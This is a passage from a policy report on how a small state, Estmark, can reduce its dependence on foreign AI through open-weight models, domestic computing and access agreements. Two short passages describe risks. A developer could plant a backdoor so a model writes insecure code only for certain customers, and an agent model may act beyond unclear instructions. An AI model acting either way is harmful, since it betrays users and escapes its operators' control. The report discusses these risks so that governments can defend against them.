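American companies are responding to this demand with products they market as "sovereign". *The Commercial Landscape of AI Sovereignty Offerings* (Meinhardt, Pava and colleagues, 2026), a brief from Stanford's institute for human-centred AI, covers those of Nvidia, Microsoft, Google, Amazon and OpenAI. Nvidia sells complete computing centres, which it calls AI factories, and the brief identifies existing or planned ones in 25 countries. These sales reportedly bring in about $30 billion, or 14 percent of Nvidia's revenue. Microsoft, Google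 and Amazon sell versions of their cloud services with extra local controls.

A government that buys Microsoft's version of these products can keep its encryption keys outside the company's cloud, so that Microsoft cannot read the stored data. A local company operates some of the clouds. But Meinhardt and colleagues conclude that the products often change the form of a country's dependence without ending it. Microsoft and Amazon have promised to go to court against any order to suspend their services in Europe, which implies that they could receive one. If such an order took effect as fast as the one to Anthropic in June, the service would stop long before a court ruled.

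CNAS's *The Sovereignty Gap in U.S. AI Statecraft* (2026) makes a similar point about the Trump administration's programme for exporting American AI. Buyers decide how the systems are set up and governed, while the chips, the leading models and the cloud services stay under American control. A buyer should therefore ask which part of its dependence a "sovereign" product removes. Local encryption keys may be worth paying for if the worry is that foreign officials might read patient records, but they do nothing to keep a model available.

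### Adapting an open-weight model

A country can build on an open-weight model that someone else has paid to train. Its engineers take the published parameters and continue training on local material, such as laws, medical records or everyday writing in the national language. This needs a small fraction of the original computing, which is why Woodward and Rogoyski put the cost at less than $10 million per model.

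The adapted model keeps most of the strengths and weaknesses of the original. Extra training can teach it Estmark's legal vocabulary, but won't make it excellent at programming if the original was mediocre. When a much better base model appears, the country must either repeat the work on that model or keep using one that falls further behind each year.

Meta's Llama is still the most common base model, used in 14 of the 25 projects in the CNAS index that disclose their base model. Chinese models were almost absent before 2025 and now appear in projects in six countries, including Egypt, Singapore and the UAE. Projects that began with Llama may have good reasons to keep it, since engineers know it well and replacing it costs money, but the strongest open models today are mostly Chinese.

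### Running a model at home

Woodward and Rogoyski recommend that states keep a dependable fallback by storing the parameters of open-weight models themselves and owning enough computing to run them, since a foreign government could close a download site as easily as an online service. They also recommend regularly switching important systems over to the domestic model as a test.

The largest open models need a lot of hardware. Storing Kimi K3's 2.8 trillion parameters at one byte each would fill the memory of 20 chips with 140 gigabytes apiece, and answering questions takes additional memory. Moonshot recommends groups of at least 64 chips. At the cluster prices above, each group would cost about $2 million to $3 million, and a government that used the model heavily would need many groups.

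Smaller models are much cheaper to run and are good enough for many jobs, including much defensive cyber work, such as sorting through logs and deciding which flaws to fix first. Epoch AI's *Top 10 Data Insights and Gradient Updates of 2025* found that the best open models that fit on a consumer graphics card perform as well as frontier models did a year or less earlier.

A state that runs its own model also becomes responsible for containing it. Moonshot warns that Kimi K3 may make unexpected decisions on a user's behalf when instructions are unclear. With a closed model, the developer may notice when an agent misbehaves and stop it. If the model ran in Estmark's data centre, government staff would have to limit what it can access and be able to stop it.

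### How far the open models lag

The lag depends on the task. *Anton Leicht on how middle powers avoid losing everything*, a summary of his interview, puts the general lag at about four months. Epoch AI's *Data Insights* reported in October 2026 that on cyber tasks the best open-weight model, GLM-5.3 from the Chinese company Z.ai, was six to seven months behind closed models. That is at the upper end of the four to seven months British testers found for two other models.

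These estimates compare publicly available models. The gap with models that developers have finished but not released is larger. Estmark's own gap would be larger still, because its staff would need time to choose, test and adapt a new model. If that took six months, a lag of four to seven months would become ten to thirteen months by the time a hospital could use the model.

Leicht expects open models to fall further behind closed ones. Developers of open models have often relied on distillation from closed models, which becomes harder when the best ones are available only to approved customers. By contrast, Woodward and Rogoyski take the release of Kimi K3 as a sign that the gap in general ability can close quickly. Both views are extrapolations from little evidence. A government that depends on open models should measure the lag on its own tasks every year, because a fallback that is adequate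 now may not remain adequate.

### Why the best open models are Chinese, and what that risks

American companies such as Meta initially led in publishing the parameters of powerful models, but Chinese companies have since overtaken them. The most likely reason is commercial. OpenAI and Anthropic sell access to models that nobody else can run, so publishing the parameters would destroy much of their business. A Chinese developer with weaker models loses less by publishing, and can gain foreign users who would never send their data to a server in China. Those users also run the model on their own chips, so they don't use up the developer's scarce supply.

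Running such a model in Estmark would keep the data in Estmark, but other risks remain. A developer could train a model to behave badly only in rare circumstances, for example by writing insecure code for a certain kind of customer, and ordinary tests might never trigger that behavior. A developer in any country could do this, but it matters more when the developer answers to a government that might want to spy on the user. Estmark could reduce the risk by having people or a different model check any code that goes into important systems.

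Beijing could also cut off the supply by forbidding its companies to publish future models, perhaps after someone used one to attack Chinese targets. Estmark would keep the models it had stored, but they would become outdated.

### The American dispute of July 2026

In July 2026 the US government was reportedly considering restrictions on Chinese open-weight models. Woodward and Rogoyski describe objections from two groups. On 22 July the Little Tech Association wrote to the White House's science adviser and the Commerce Secretary on behalf of 179 founders and member companies. It wanted safeguards to depend on what a model can do and who uses it, and American companies to keep access to open models already available worldwide. On 24 July Microsoft, Nvidia, Meta, IBM, Mistral and others argued that defenders need models as capable as the attackers', and that relying on a few closed models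 creates single points of failure.

OpenAI and Anthropic did not sign the July statement as first published, and they were arguing the opposite in Washington that week. Both sides had money at stake. Nvidia sells chips to people who run open models, many start-ups build their products on open models, and the closed developers compete with those models. These interests don't make the arguments wrong, but an outside state shouldn't treat either side as neutral experts.

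The Little Tech letter drew a distinction that Estmark could use in its own rules. It accepted stricter security requirements for government systems that use models controlled or operated remotely by companies in adversary countries. It opposed them for models with published parameters that a domestic company runs itself, if the foreign developer has no continuing control or access to data.

American restrictions on open-weight models could affect Estmark even if they applied only to American companies. Estmark might lose access through American cloud services and download sites, and Washington could ask its allies to adopt the same ban. Open-weight models are supposed to protect a country from losing access to American closed models, but they would offer less protection if Washington could restrict both. Storing a copy of the weights before any ban would help, although it would not settle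 a diplomatic dispute about using them.

### What Estmark can buy

Estmark can't afford a frontier cluster, but one year of its AI budget would cover all the cheaper measures.

| Item | Cost |
|---|---|
| Domestic computers for running models | $150 million |
| An evaluation body | $40 million |
| Ten adapted models at $5 million each | $50 million |
| Left over | $260 million |
| Total | $500 million |

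The evaluation body would have about 45 people at the British cost per head, three times as many as the small team priced earlier. Part of the remaining $260 million already pays for research and for the foreign models that Estmark uses. Even if the government saved the full $260 million each year for a frontier cluster, it would need 12 to 19 years to buy one at today's prices.

The $150 million is the hardest item to justify. If the domestic computers could take over both systems in the audit within two days, they would save $3.2 million on the cyber-defence tool and $500,000 on the office assistant in an 18-day outage. Estmark would need about 40 such outages to recover the cost. The case is much stronger if the outage lasts and no foreign replacement is available, because losing both systems for a year would cost about $256 million. It is also stronger if the computers do useful work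 every day, such as handling medical records the government does not want to send abroad.

Estmark could start smaller. Five groups of 64 chips would cost $10 million to $16 million, plus a building and staff, and might be enough for the cyber-defence tool alone. The government could then expand if the tool worked well on an open-weight model.

Even the full package leaves some threats largely untouched:

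| Threat | What the package does |
|---|---|
| A foreign developer withdraws its model | Keeps public services running with a weaker one, but does little for private companies |
| Attackers use a frontier model | Gives defenders a model that is several months older |
| Washington stops selling chips to Estmark | Existing chips keep working until they fail or become obsolete |
| China stops publishing models | Stored models keep working but fall behind |
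| A foreign developer releases a dangerous model | Testers can warn people, but Estmark has no say in the release |

Attackers are the most serious problem, because waiting for a better open model does not help if they already have that capability. They may get it by stealing an account, tricking a closed model or working for a state that trains its own. Woodward and Rogoyski argue that spending on basic security in essential services almost certainly protects a poor state better today than spending on training. For Estmark, that makes replacing old hospital software and default passwords a better first use of the $260 million than training an eleventh model.

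## Negotiating access to foreign frontier models

Even with its own computers and a store of open-weight models, Estmark would defend its hospitals with tools several months behind the best ones. To get better tools, it would have to negotiate with a foreign developer and that developer's home government. The developer decides whom to sell to, at what price and with what support, and the government decides whether the sale is legal.

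Estmark's contract with a developer does not bind the US government, which never signed it. If the US government orders the developer to stop the service, the contract may not place much of a duty on the developer either, because supply contracts usually excuse a company that stops a service to comply with the law. Even if the US government promised Estmark access, an American company could still decide that the market was too small to serve. Estmark therefore needs agreements with both the US government and the developer.

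### Who has had the restricted models

Developers now sometimes sell their models in tiers and offer the most capable version only to organisations they have approved. Anthropic's Project Glasswing, which began in early April 2026, is the best-documented case. It gave defenders early access to Mythos Preview, the forerunner of Mythos 5, to find and fix flaws in their software. Anthropic named eleven other launch partners, all American, including Apple, Microsoft and JPMorganChase, and gave access to more than 40 further organisations. British banks were due to get access next, according to Bloomberg's *Anthropic Plans to Bring Mythos to UK Banks Within the Next Week* (2026).

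On 2 June Anthropic extended Project Glasswing to about 150 more organisations in over 15 countries. The company's *Expanding Project Glasswing* states that this followed several weeks of work with the US government, among others, and that each new organisation had to meet security requirements first. Glenbrook's *Anthropic Scales Claude Mythos to Critical Infrastructure in 15+ Countries* cites a Financial Times list of 14 countries friendly to the United States, including Canada, France, Germany, India, Japan and South Korea. Ten days after the expansion, the June directive barred organisations in all 14 countries from Mythos 5.

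Glasswing's members are mostly companies and other bodies that run or maintain important systems, so a government whose power company is a member does not itself have access to the model. A country with no members still gets some protection. The early partners found more than 10,000 serious flaws, and anyone who uses the affected software benefits once its maker releases a fix. But nobody in Glasswing will be looking for flaws in software that only Estmark's hospitals use.

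OpenAI has a similar tier. *Anthropic Scales Claude Mythos to 16 Countries* (Liyanage, 2026) mentions GPT-5.5-Cyber, a rival cybersecurity model that OpenAI had launched for testing. OpenAI later limited GPT-5.6 similarly.

By July 2026 access had become a worry inside NATO, whose mutual-defence treaty evidently gave allies no right to software they might need to defend themselves. *US control of frontier AI looms over NATO summit* (Stanciuc, 2026) relays Politico's report that Washington decided which allies could use the most advanced models. American agencies were testing Mythos for cyber defence and espionage, while EU institutions were openly asking for access and few governments apart from Britain's had been able to evaluate it. The alliance met in Ankara on 7 and 8 July, a week after Washington had lifted its controls, and the official agenda barely touched the subject.

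### Agreements for public services

Some governments have signed agreements with developers about using AI in public services. Britain signed a memorandum of understanding with Anthropic in February 2025 on how its Claude models could improve public services. A memorandum with OpenAI, signed that July, covers possible uses in areas such as justice, defence and education, along with investment in data centres and the sharing of technical information with the UK's AI Security Institute.

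Neither memorandum is legally binding. They mostly commit the two sides to explore things together, which helps a ministry start a pilot project but gives it no claim to a model the developer withdraws. Departments still have to buy the service under an ordinary contract, and their protection depends on its terms.

OpenAI also offers governments data-centre partnerships called Stargate, but Leicht considers most of them too limited to supply a whole economy. He thinks the UK-US Tech Prosperity Deal of September 2025 came closest to what a middle power needs. That deal has stalled. American officials reportedly suspended it in December 2025 over unrelated trade complaints about Britain's food standards and digital tax, even though Britain had negotiated with both the developers and their home government.

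### What the UAE gave for chips

The United Arab Emirates has made the largest bargain of this kind. Under a partnership announced in May 2025, it agreed to align its national-security rules with American ones and to stop American technology from leaking to third countries. It also agreed to invest in American data centres at least as large as the ones it would build at home. In return, the United States was reportedly willing to let it import up to 500,000 of Nvidia's best chips a year, a fifth of them for the Emirati company G42 and the rest for American companies operating there. G42 had already cut its ties with Chinese suppliers to work with Microsoft.

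The chips arrived more slowly than news coverage had suggested. In November 2025 the Commerce Department approved up to 35,000 chips for G42, about a third of the company's reported annual share. Chatham House still considers the deal a success for the UAE, which became Stargate's first foreign partner.

Estmark could copy the security rules but not the investment. A one-gigawatt data centre costs almost $40 billion, which is nearly 80 years of Estmark's AI budget. The UAE's deal also did not exempt it from the June directive, which applied to every destination.

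### The San Francisco Declaration

Pax Silica, the American-led initiative on AI supply chains, might look like a more affordable way in. On 15 November 2026 ten of its participants signed the San Francisco Declaration on the Secure Foundations of Enduring Prosperity. Tulsa Today's *Secure Foundations* (2026) reproduces the text and lists the signatories as the United States, Australia, India, Israel, Japan, South Korea, Qatar, Singapore, the UAE and the United Kingdom. They plan five working groups:

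- policies that favour innovation
- the use of AI in key sectors
- cooperation along the supply chain
- "safe harbors" and hubs for supply-chain security
- the security and resilience of AI itself

The declaration does not mention access to models. Its preamble recognises the importance of "mutually beneficial access to emerging technologies", and the rest is about protecting technology from theft, hostile control and unauthorised transfer. Its definition of sensitive technology includes software and knowledge essential to AI supply chains, which could easily cover a frontier model. If so, Washington could more easily cite the declaration to withhold a model than Estmark could to obtain one.

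The text is also not binding. According to 凤凰网's *美国联合9国签署AI供应链安全宣言，欧盟准备跟进* (2026), it creates no common list of controlled technologies and no joint export limits. China's foreign ministry responded by criticising "exclusive" small circles in AI, so signing may strain a country's relations with China even though it has no legal effect.

The EU, Germany, the Netherlands and Greece had joined Pax Silica in June, while Fable 5 was still offline, according to Evertiq's *EU ansluter sig till Pax Silica för AI och halvledare* (25 June 2026). But they did not sign the declaration in San Francisco. Euronews' *Trump's upgrade of US-led AI alliance runs into European resistance* (2026) reported that EU countries had objected to the declaration's vague definitions, its use of the word "superintelligence" and the risk to their freedom to regulate. A News reported that the European Commission, Germany,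 Sweden and the Netherlands were expected to sign the following week, but there seems to be no public report that they did.

Key4biz's *Pax Silica USA e “dichiarazione di San Francisco”* warns that European governments could end up coordinating export restrictions with Washington without an equivalent guarantee of access to technology. Governments have good reason to ask for that guarantee before signing, because they will have less to offer once they have promised to protect the supply chain.

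### What an outside state can offer or withhold

An outside state may have five kinds of asset, and they lose their value in different ways.

- Components. A firm that makes a part nobody else can make gives its government something to bargain with until a competitor catches up. Chatham House advises states to concentrate investment on one or two such niches, but nobody knows which firms will matter in the 2030s.
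- Energy and sites. Developers need power quickly, so a country that can connect a large data centre within a year has something valuable. The host's position is weakest before construction, when the developer can still go elsewhere, and improves once the buildings are up. American law still governs the chips inside.
- Data. Health records or industrial measurements may be useful for training, but a state can't take data back after a developer has copied them. It does better to keep them on its own machines and sell supervised access.
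- Skilled staff. Engineers can emigrate, and a government that tried to stop them would probably drive more of them away. Good universities and research visas are an attraction to offer, and a poor threat.
- A large market. This works for the EU and much less well for Estmark. Five countries of Estmark's size that negotiated together would represent $1 billion a year to the largest developer instead of $200 million, provided none of them accepted a separate deal.

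### When a threat to withhold is credible

A threat works when it would hurt the other side soon, the other side cannot quickly find a substitute, and the country making it can bear its own losses. China met these conditions in 2025. In April it restricted exports of rare earths and the magnets made from them, and within weeks some car factories in other countries had to stop production. As part of the truce that followed, the United States lifted its new restrictions on selling chip-design software to China. China had used its control of a material to regain access to American software, which is close to what Estmark would want to do. But China dominates the processing of these metals, and its economy is far larger than Estmark's and can more easily absorb the losses.

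Japan's experience is a more useful warning for a mid-sized country. In July 2019, during a dispute with South Korea over wartime forced labour, Japan tightened export controls on three chemicals that Korean companies needed to make chips and displays. Korean chip production continued. The South Korean government paid for domestic substitutes, Korean companies found other suppliers, and some Japanese firms expanded production in Korea to keep their customers. Japan lifted the controls in 2023. By then, its exporters had lost business that they would not easily win back.

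ASML's monopoly seems to strengthen the Dutch position, but withholding its most advanced machines would hurt the company badly. IO+'s *ASML, Airbus and Siemens launch European tech coalition* (2026) reports that the company earns 1 percent of its revenue in Europe and sells these machines almost entirely to the United States and East Asia. The Netherlands also does not have sole control over ASML's exports. The US Congress is adding provisions to a defence bill that would further restrict ASML's sales and servicing of older machines in China, although the Dutch and French governments oppose them.

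If a government threatens to withhold a component, the United States can respond by imposing tariffs, blocking chip exports or sharing less intelligence. It can also pay the firm that makes the component to open a factory in Arizona, or encourage an American company to buy the firm. The government therefore needs investment-review powers before it makes the threat, and even then it may not be able to stop the firm from building its next factory abroad.

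### Leicht's case for importing AI

Leicht would prefer middle powers to import frontier models under long-term, government-backed agreements rather than build their own. He thinks these countries need the best models because their companies, ministries and armed forces will face opponents who have them. He considers ordinary subscriptions too unreliable for such important access, since young companies keep changing their prices and products. He favours trading "compute for access", in which a country provides data centres that developers need and gets guaranteed use of their models in return.

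He divides the importer's risk into three levels, each of which needs a different remedy:

| Risk | Example | Remedy |
|---|---|---|
| Overcharging | The price rises every year | Software that can switch between suppliers |
| Throttling | The developer diverts scarce computing to its own training runs | Suppliers in several countries, and some domestic computing |
| Cut-off | The home government forbids the service | Secure domestic systems for defence, and a weaker allied model as a fallback |

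Governments often pay for protection against the wrong risk. A second American supplier keeps the price down but does little against a US government order to restrict access. Estmark's audit missed the risk of throttling. A service that slows to half its normal speed doesn't count as an outage, and the developer can always blame a chip shortage. Governments also can't stockpile the service as they can oil.

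In the interview in which he estimated the cost of his moonshot, Leicht also advised governments to sign deals with companies rather than with Washington, whose technology deals tend to get caught up in other disputes. He argued that a developer or chipmaker that had invested billions in a country's data centres would lobby against cutting that country off. The stalled British deal supports his view of Washington, but there is less support for his view of the companies, since Anthropic's foreign business did not prevent the June 2026 directive.

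The main objection to negotiating access is that no promise reliably binds a home government in a crisis. A president who thinks a model endangers the country will restrict it first and deal with allies later, and trade agreements generally contain national security exceptions. Leicht accepts that a country cannot escape this risk entirely. He calls a cut-off a "nuclear option" because it would ruin the exporting country's credibility and its companies' business for a long time.

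The June directive makes that deterrent look weaker than he suggests. Washington cut off the whole world for 18 days, and American developers still had plenty of foreign customers afterwards. A long cut-off aimed at one ally might damage American credibility more, or it might damage it less, because other allies could assume that their own situation was different.

This objection is weaker than it seems, because most disputes over access will not be crises. They will be about which countries get a model in the first month, who gets computing power during a shortage, and how long an old version stays available. Officials settle such questions every week, and a country with a written agreement can cite it. There is no sign that anyone in June meant to punish Canada or Japan. Allies lost access because the order made no exception for them, and an earlier agreement would at least have given someone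 in Washington a reason to write one.

### Clauses for an access agreement

Chatham House recommends that agreements specify access guarantees, the treatment of data and the conditions under which either side may suspend them. Five clauses matter most for Estmark, and each means something different to the developer and to the US government.

| Clause | What the developer can honour | What only Washington can honour |
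|---|---|---|
| Notice period | Warning before it retires a model or changes the terms | Warning before an export order takes effect |
| Continuity for critical services | Priority for hospitals and cyber defence in a shortage | An exemption for them from any order |
| Locally held copy | Supplying and updating the copy | Permission to export it and keep it running |
| Equal treatment | The same release date, price and share of capacity as American customers | The same chance of approval for restricted models |
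| Dispute procedure | Binding arbitration and refunds | Urgent talks with officials who can change the order |

The notice period should match the time Estmark needs to switch. In an 18-day outage, 40 days' notice would prevent the whole $5.1 million loss, because both systems in the audit would have replacements running before the service stopped. Three days' notice would save $1.5 million, the office assistant's share. Extending it to 22 days would save nothing more, since the cyber-defence tool would still be missing for the full 18 days. If Washington offered a compromise of two weeks, Estmark should ask for something else instead.

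Washington is unlikely to promise 40 days for a model it considers dangerous, because attackers could use the model in the meantime. Estmark may find it easier to secure continued access for critical services. Before any order is issued, it could ask for its cyber-defence centre and main hospitals to be put on a list of exempt organisations, like the annex to Lutnick's second letter. The Commerce Department should sign this part itself, because it can issue such letters without the State Department's agreement.

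A locally held copy of the model is in theory the strongest protection against losing access, but it is also the hardest to obtain. Estmark would keep the model's weights in a secure data centre and run them if the service stopped. The developer would worry about theft, and would probably want sealed hardware that needs regular authorisation from its headquarters in California. If the authorisation stopped along with the service, the copy would fail when Estmark needed it, so the agreement should let it run without any contact for a fixed period, say 90 days. The developer would also have to replace the copy with each major release to keep it up to date.

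Equal treatment protects Estmark from getting later or worse service than Americans, but it would not have helped in June, when Americans also lost access to both models. The clause also has to specify which Americans it means, because parity with the general public is of little use if the best models go only to approved partners.

Arbitration can be effective against the developer, because courts in most countries enforce arbitral awards. But it is slow, and if a government ordered the cut-off, the developer would reply that the law left it no choice. The contract can still require the developer to tell Estmark about an order at once, challenge the order where it has grounds, keep older models running if the order allows, and refund what Estmark has paid. Washington won't let an arbitrator review its security decisions, so the most Estmark can realistically expect from it is a named official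 who must take Estmark's call within a day.

### Estmark and its component maker

Suppose the Estmark firm that makes the chip component sells $600 million of it a year, its customers keep three months' supply in stock, and a rival would need two years to make the same part. Even with that advantage, if Estmark had stopped exports on the first day of an outage like June's, the service would have returned before the firm's customers ran out of stock. The firm would have lost about $30 million in sales, nearly six times what the outage cost the government.

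The threat isn't much more useful in a long dispute. Losing both systems for a year with no foreign replacement would cost Estmark about $256 million, less than half of the firm's yearly sales. American officials could do the same calculation and conclude that Estmark was bluffing. If it wasn't bluffing, the shortage would begin in the fourth month and last until the rival was ready. The first to suffer would be chipmakers, many of them in Taiwan and South Korea, which had done nothing to Estmark. Afterwards they would keep buying from the rival as a precaution.

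An offer would serve Estmark better. The firm could promise American developers' chip suppliers priority whenever the component is scarce, and Estmark could help pay for a larger factory. In return, Estmark would ask Washington for a place on the continuity list and the developer for equal treatment and a local copy. The agreement could add that the priority lapses if Estmark loses access for more than 60 days. The firm would still sell to everyone, but customers in a country that had cut Estmark off would no longer be served first. Estmark would lose almost nothing by doing this, so Washington would have more reason to believe it would follow through.

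The offer has limits. Priority is worth little when the component is plentiful, and nothing once a rival can make it, so Estmark should negotiate while demand for chips is high. The firm's owners also have to agree, and may want compensation for turning away a customer who would pay more. A 60-day trigger would also leave the hospitals relying on the domestic computers for the first two months.

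## Choosing a combination of strategies

Estmark lacks the resources to pursue every option, and some of them conflict. The table rates six options for a country of Estmark's size. The ratings are judgements, and a larger state would score higher on influence.

| Option | Cost | Time to effect | Influence over developers | Protection against loss of access | Protection against misuse | Reversibility |
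|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ratifying | Very low | Days | Very low | Very low | Very low | High |
| Adopting | Low | 1 to 2 years | Medium | Very low | Low | Medium |
| National evaluation body | Low | About 1 year | Medium | Low | Medium | High |
| Domestic inference | Medium | 1 to 2 years | Low | Medium | Medium | Medium |
| Frontier training | Very high | 3 years or more | Low | High, but brief | Medium | Low |
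| Negotiated access | Medium | 6 months or more | Low | Medium | High | Low |

### Reasons for the ratings

Ratifying standards takes a minister's time, and adopting them costs the salaries of a few officials. A small testing team would cost less than 3 percent of Estmark's AI budget. Computers for domestic inference cost more, and a frontier cluster would use up the whole budget for six to ten years. Negotiated access may need little cash, but Estmark would have to make concessions, such as help with a larger component factory.

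An endorsement takes effect as soon as the minister signs it. Laws are slower. The EU could not enforce its rules on general-purpose models until two years after the AI Act became law, though a purchasing rule could be ready in months. A testing team needs about a year to hire people and set up secure machines. A government could install a few computers in an existing building fairly quickly, but getting power for a frontier cluster might take three years. Negotiation can also take time, and even the UAE waited six months for the US government to approve chips for G42.

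Estmark has the most influence through law and testing. To keep its local profits, a developer will probably hand over documents that the law requires, and developers have fixed flaws that British testers reported, but neither law nor testing gives Estmark a say in how a model is trained. Endorsing a developer's standards gives Estmark no way to check anything. Running or training its own models lets Estmark do more without a foreign developer and gives it slightly more bargaining power as a customer. In negotiations over access, Estmark would use most of its bargaining power just to get the model.

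Neither an endorsement nor a law can make a foreign company keep selling, and a strict law may drive one away. Testers help a little because they know which replacements work. Domestic inference keeps essential services running on weaker models. Chatham House considers foreign open models significantly better for a state than foreign proprietary ones, though still a form of dependence. A national frontier model would protect Estmark well until the model fell behind, but it would run on imported chips. An access agreement should help in ordinary shortages but may fail in a crisis. In *What Middle Powers Risk When AI Goes to War*, Gupta (2026) similarly finds that in military AI, aligning with a power, using several suppliers and building at home change a state's dependence but do not end it.

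Negotiated access works best against misuse because it can give defenders tools as good as the attackers'. Testing provides warnings, and domestic inference provides an older tool that no supplier can withdraw. A frontier model of its own would give Estmark a current tool, but Estmark would have to protect it from theft. An endorsement does not help a hospital under attack, and adopted rules do little about a criminal who runs an open-weight model abroad, although incident reports would help the victims.

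Some strategies are easier to reverse than others. Estmark can let an endorsement lapse and move its testers to other work. It can repeal a law, but companies will have built their procedures around it. It can use spare computers to process medical records. A frontier project is much harder to stop, because the money has already been spent and the firms that depend on it will lobby for more. Concessions made to gain access to a model can also outlast the model. G42, for example, would struggle to rebuild its ties with Chinese suppliers if it stopped receiving American chips.

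### Where the options conflict

Suppose Estmark's health ministry asks a developer for priority access during shortages while the country's regulator threatens the same company with a $40 million fine. The company will bring up the fine in the access talks, and its home government may too. ECFR notes that the United States used its technological dominance to demand trade and regulatory concessions even from Britain.

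Strict rules can also delay a launch, and the cost depends on how much better the new model is. If Estmark's cyber-defence tool is worth $200,000 a day and a new version would be worth 20 percent more, a 30-day wait for local tests costs $1.2 million. The wait may be worth that much if the tests find a serious flaw. A developer may blame regulation for a delay with another cause, such as a shortage of chips.

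Aligning with one home government can restrict what a state does later. Brookings describes a draft State Department letter, which Reuters reported in August 2026, to the 35 countries that had signed an American statement on AI in June. The draft said a state could not combine its commitment to Pax Silica with "duplicative initiatives whose expectations conflict with our own". The immediate target was a Chinese-led AI organisation that Kazakhstan had joined while also signing Pax Silica. But the draft did not name China, so the wording could also cover a joint project between, say, Japan and the EU. Reuters could not establish whether Washington would send the letter.

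A government that funds national champions has a reason to regulate them less strictly, though the evidence is indirect. Tran (2026), in *Brokerage in the Black Box*, describes how European policymakers and firms worried that strict disclosure duties in the AI Act would hurt competitiveness. Early drafts had demanding rules on explaining high-risk systems, but the final Act lets authorities require disclosure only where it is "strictly necessary", a term it does not define. In a 2022 survey that Tran cites, half of AI start-ups expected the Act to slow innovation in the EU, and 16 percent were considering halting AI development or moving abroad. Start-ups had an interest in giving these answers, and none of this shows that subsidies caused the change in the disclosure rules.

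Estmark could avoid some of this by setting its compute threshold high enough to exempt the small models its own companies build. Its ministers would then have no domestic company to protect from the law. But the US government calls laws discriminatory when, in practice, they bind only foreign companies.

An independent frontier project would conflict with access talks more directly. Brookings expects that even a carefully presented joint effort could lead Washington to put conditions on chip licences, tighten cloud contracts or use security relationships to discourage members. Stanford FSI notes that Washington could also offer some members separate deals.

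### Where they help each other

Officials need an evaluation body to check what developers report under adopted rules. If a developer reports that a model refuses to help with cyberattacks, testers can try the same requests in Estmark's language and ask the developer about any difference. The law also gives testers access to documents they could otherwise only request as a favour.

Testing and domestic inference can share chips and engineers. The team that tests an open-weight model by attacking it can also prepare it as the hospital fallback, and will already know its weaknesses. A working fallback also helps in access talks, because Estmark can turn down a bad offer.

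Countries can combine their markets in the same way. *Middle Powers Can Lead on AI Safety* (PYMNTS, 2026) summarises a proposal by Gordon LaForge and Robert Orr that middle powers make access to their combined markets conditional on pre-release testing and independent audits. The countries would also share testing facilities and an incident-monitoring system. Estmark could then take part in applying rules that it could not enforce alone.

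### Carnegie's four scenarios

The best combination depends partly on how AI develops. *How Middle Powers Can Survive the AI Race* (Winter-Levy et al., 2026) bases the choice on two variables. One is how fast the leading models improve. The other is the "frontier premium", meaning how much better those models are than cheap substitutes such as open-source ones. Combining the two gives four scenarios, each with its own best strategy.

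Carnegie defines Chokepoint World as fast progress with a large gap. This report infers the positions of the other three in the table from their names, and their strategies from the two variables rather than from Carnegie's wording.

| Scenario | Progress | Gap | What it favours |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chokepoint World | Fast | Large | A place in the supply chain that makes a cut-off costly for the United States |
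| Tiered Access | Slow | Large | Agreements that put the country in a high tier |
| Transform or Die | Fast | Small | Rapid change in firms and public services, and strong defences |
| Adopt for Advantage | Slow | Small | Using cheap models from several suppliers better than others do |

In Chokepoint World, large amounts of computing power produce dramatic gains, developers learn to block distillation, and export controls help the United States keep its lead in chips. American security agencies then push to restrict the best models, which have military uses. Some allied government agencies may still get access, but the public mostly will not. The research group Forethought suggests that allies bargain with the United States, which needs their help to stay ahead of China.

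Winter-Levy recommends looking for leverage in the supply chain in almost every scenario, and expects that leverage to be most useful in the scenarios that are worst for middle powers. Where the right choice is unclear, governments should keep their options open and gather information. But waiting for certainty also has a downside. Taiwan would be worse off today if it had not invested in semiconductors in the early 1980s, long before anyone could be sure of the result.

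Winter-Levy acknowledges that the two variables are not independent, because heavy spending on computing may produce both fast progress and a lasting lead. When models improve slowly, a nine-month lag is a nuisance, but faster improvement could make the same lag decisive in a cyberattack.

Other writers would choose different variables. Centre for Future Generations' *Advanced AI possible futures* combines speed with whether one actor or several control advanced AI. The number of actors affects prices, since five competing developers may treat a small customer better than one would, even if all five are far ahead of the open models. The variable in AI Frontiers' *In the Race for AI Supremacy, Can Countries Stay Neutral?* is whether AI's main strategic value will be military or economic. A government can keep a military advantage to itself, but it gains from an economic one only if its companies,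 and ideally its allies, use the technology.

Much of the disagreement about strategy comes from different expectations about how far open models will lag behind the best closed ones. In *Cut Off*, Leicht criticises governments for planning on merely good-enough models and expects access to the best ones to be scarce and selective. RAND's *Strategic Autonomy in the Age of Artificial Intelligence* argues that rapid progress may leave middle powers, many of which expect to gain influence, further behind the great powers. Both conclusions would be harder to support if good open models kept arriving a few months after the closed ones.

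### Chatham House's four approaches

Chatham House's *How middle powers can weather US and Chinese AI dominance* (2026), published in February, sorts strategies by a country's strengths and relationships instead. It describes four:

- Specialise. A country audits its industries, concentrates on one or two parts of the supply chain and trades them for long-term access to models.
- Align. It commits to the United States or China in return for access and security. This suits states that face an acute threat or have little technical capacity, but it shuts them out of the rival power's technology.
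- Share. Several countries pool their money, purchasing and rules. They need a common threat, mutual trust and some way to enforce discipline, so a few Nordic states might manage it more easily than the whole EU.
- Hedge. A country combines suppliers and builds only what it most needs to control. Japan uses Nvidia chips and American cloud services but pays for its own Japanese-language models. This takes skilled staff, and may make the United States, China and Europe all suspicious.

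Estmark could specialise through its component firm and share testing with its neighbours. Full alignment with one superpower would be harder to combine with the other approaches. Chatham House calls alignment a bet that the superpower will stay willing and able to provide access, and advises states that align to keep enough expertise to leave.

### The Brookings coalition

Brookings proposed sharing on a larger scale in September 2026. Europe, Japan and South Korea would pool computing, testing and some large training runs, while each kept control of its own applications. They would concentrate on AI in hospitals, power grids, ports and factories. China already makes cheaper robots, but buyers in these sectors may care more about who operates a system, and under which country's law, than about its price.

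Public purchasing would provide much of the demand. EU public bodies buy about €2 trillion of goods, services and works a year. Half a percent of that would equal the maximum that EU and national governments have offered towards the AI gigafactories. If governments promised in advance to buy from each other's suppliers, companies could borrow against the contracts. World Trade Organization rules limit such preferences, so Brookings proposes relying on the security exceptions in those rules.

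Brookings prefers Airbus to Gaia-X as a model. Airbus had binding orders from customers and a company responsible for delivery. Gaia-X, a European project for shared cloud and data infrastructure, had a standards association and little capital, and it never produced a competitor to the American cloud companies.

The proposal would cost several hundred billion dollars over several years, and Brookings admits that existing European and national funds could provide only tens of billions. The proposal's suggested starting point, Japan's Noetra project, also relies on an American supplier. Noetra, which develops models for robots and has 44 investors, plans to use about 27,500 Nvidia chips.

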